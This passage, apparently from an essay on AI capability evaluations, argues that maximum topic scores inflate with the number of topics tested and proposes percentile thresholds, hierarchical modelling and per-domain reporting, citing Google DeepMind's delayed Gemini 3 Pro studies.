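The same logic works less well for individual topics, because the highest score depends on how many topics the evaluator tried. For a model with an average of 14 points and a standard deviation of 4.7 between topics, the highest true effect is typically about 18 points among three topics, about 21 among ten, and nearly 24 among thirty. The same model would usually stay under a 20-point threshold if the developer tested three topics but exceed it if they tested thirty. Sampling error would raise all three figures.

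A percentile avoids this. The threshold could require that no more than one topic in ten within a domain has an effect above 20 points. The model in this example would only just meet that requirement. Testing more topics would make the estimate of that share more accurate without pushing it up. The evaluator should calculate the share from a hierarchical model, so that noise doesn't make too many topics look dangerous.

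There are too few domains to use percentiles, so the practical rule is to apply the threshold to each domain separately and judge the model by the highest-risk one. With three domains, as with three topics, a fourth could easily be worse. A developer that says its model is below the threshold should name the domains it tested, give the score and margin of error for each, and state which dangerous domains it left out. Google DeepMind's nine studies come close to reporting all of this for Gemini 3 Pro, but the company published them four months after clearing the model for release.
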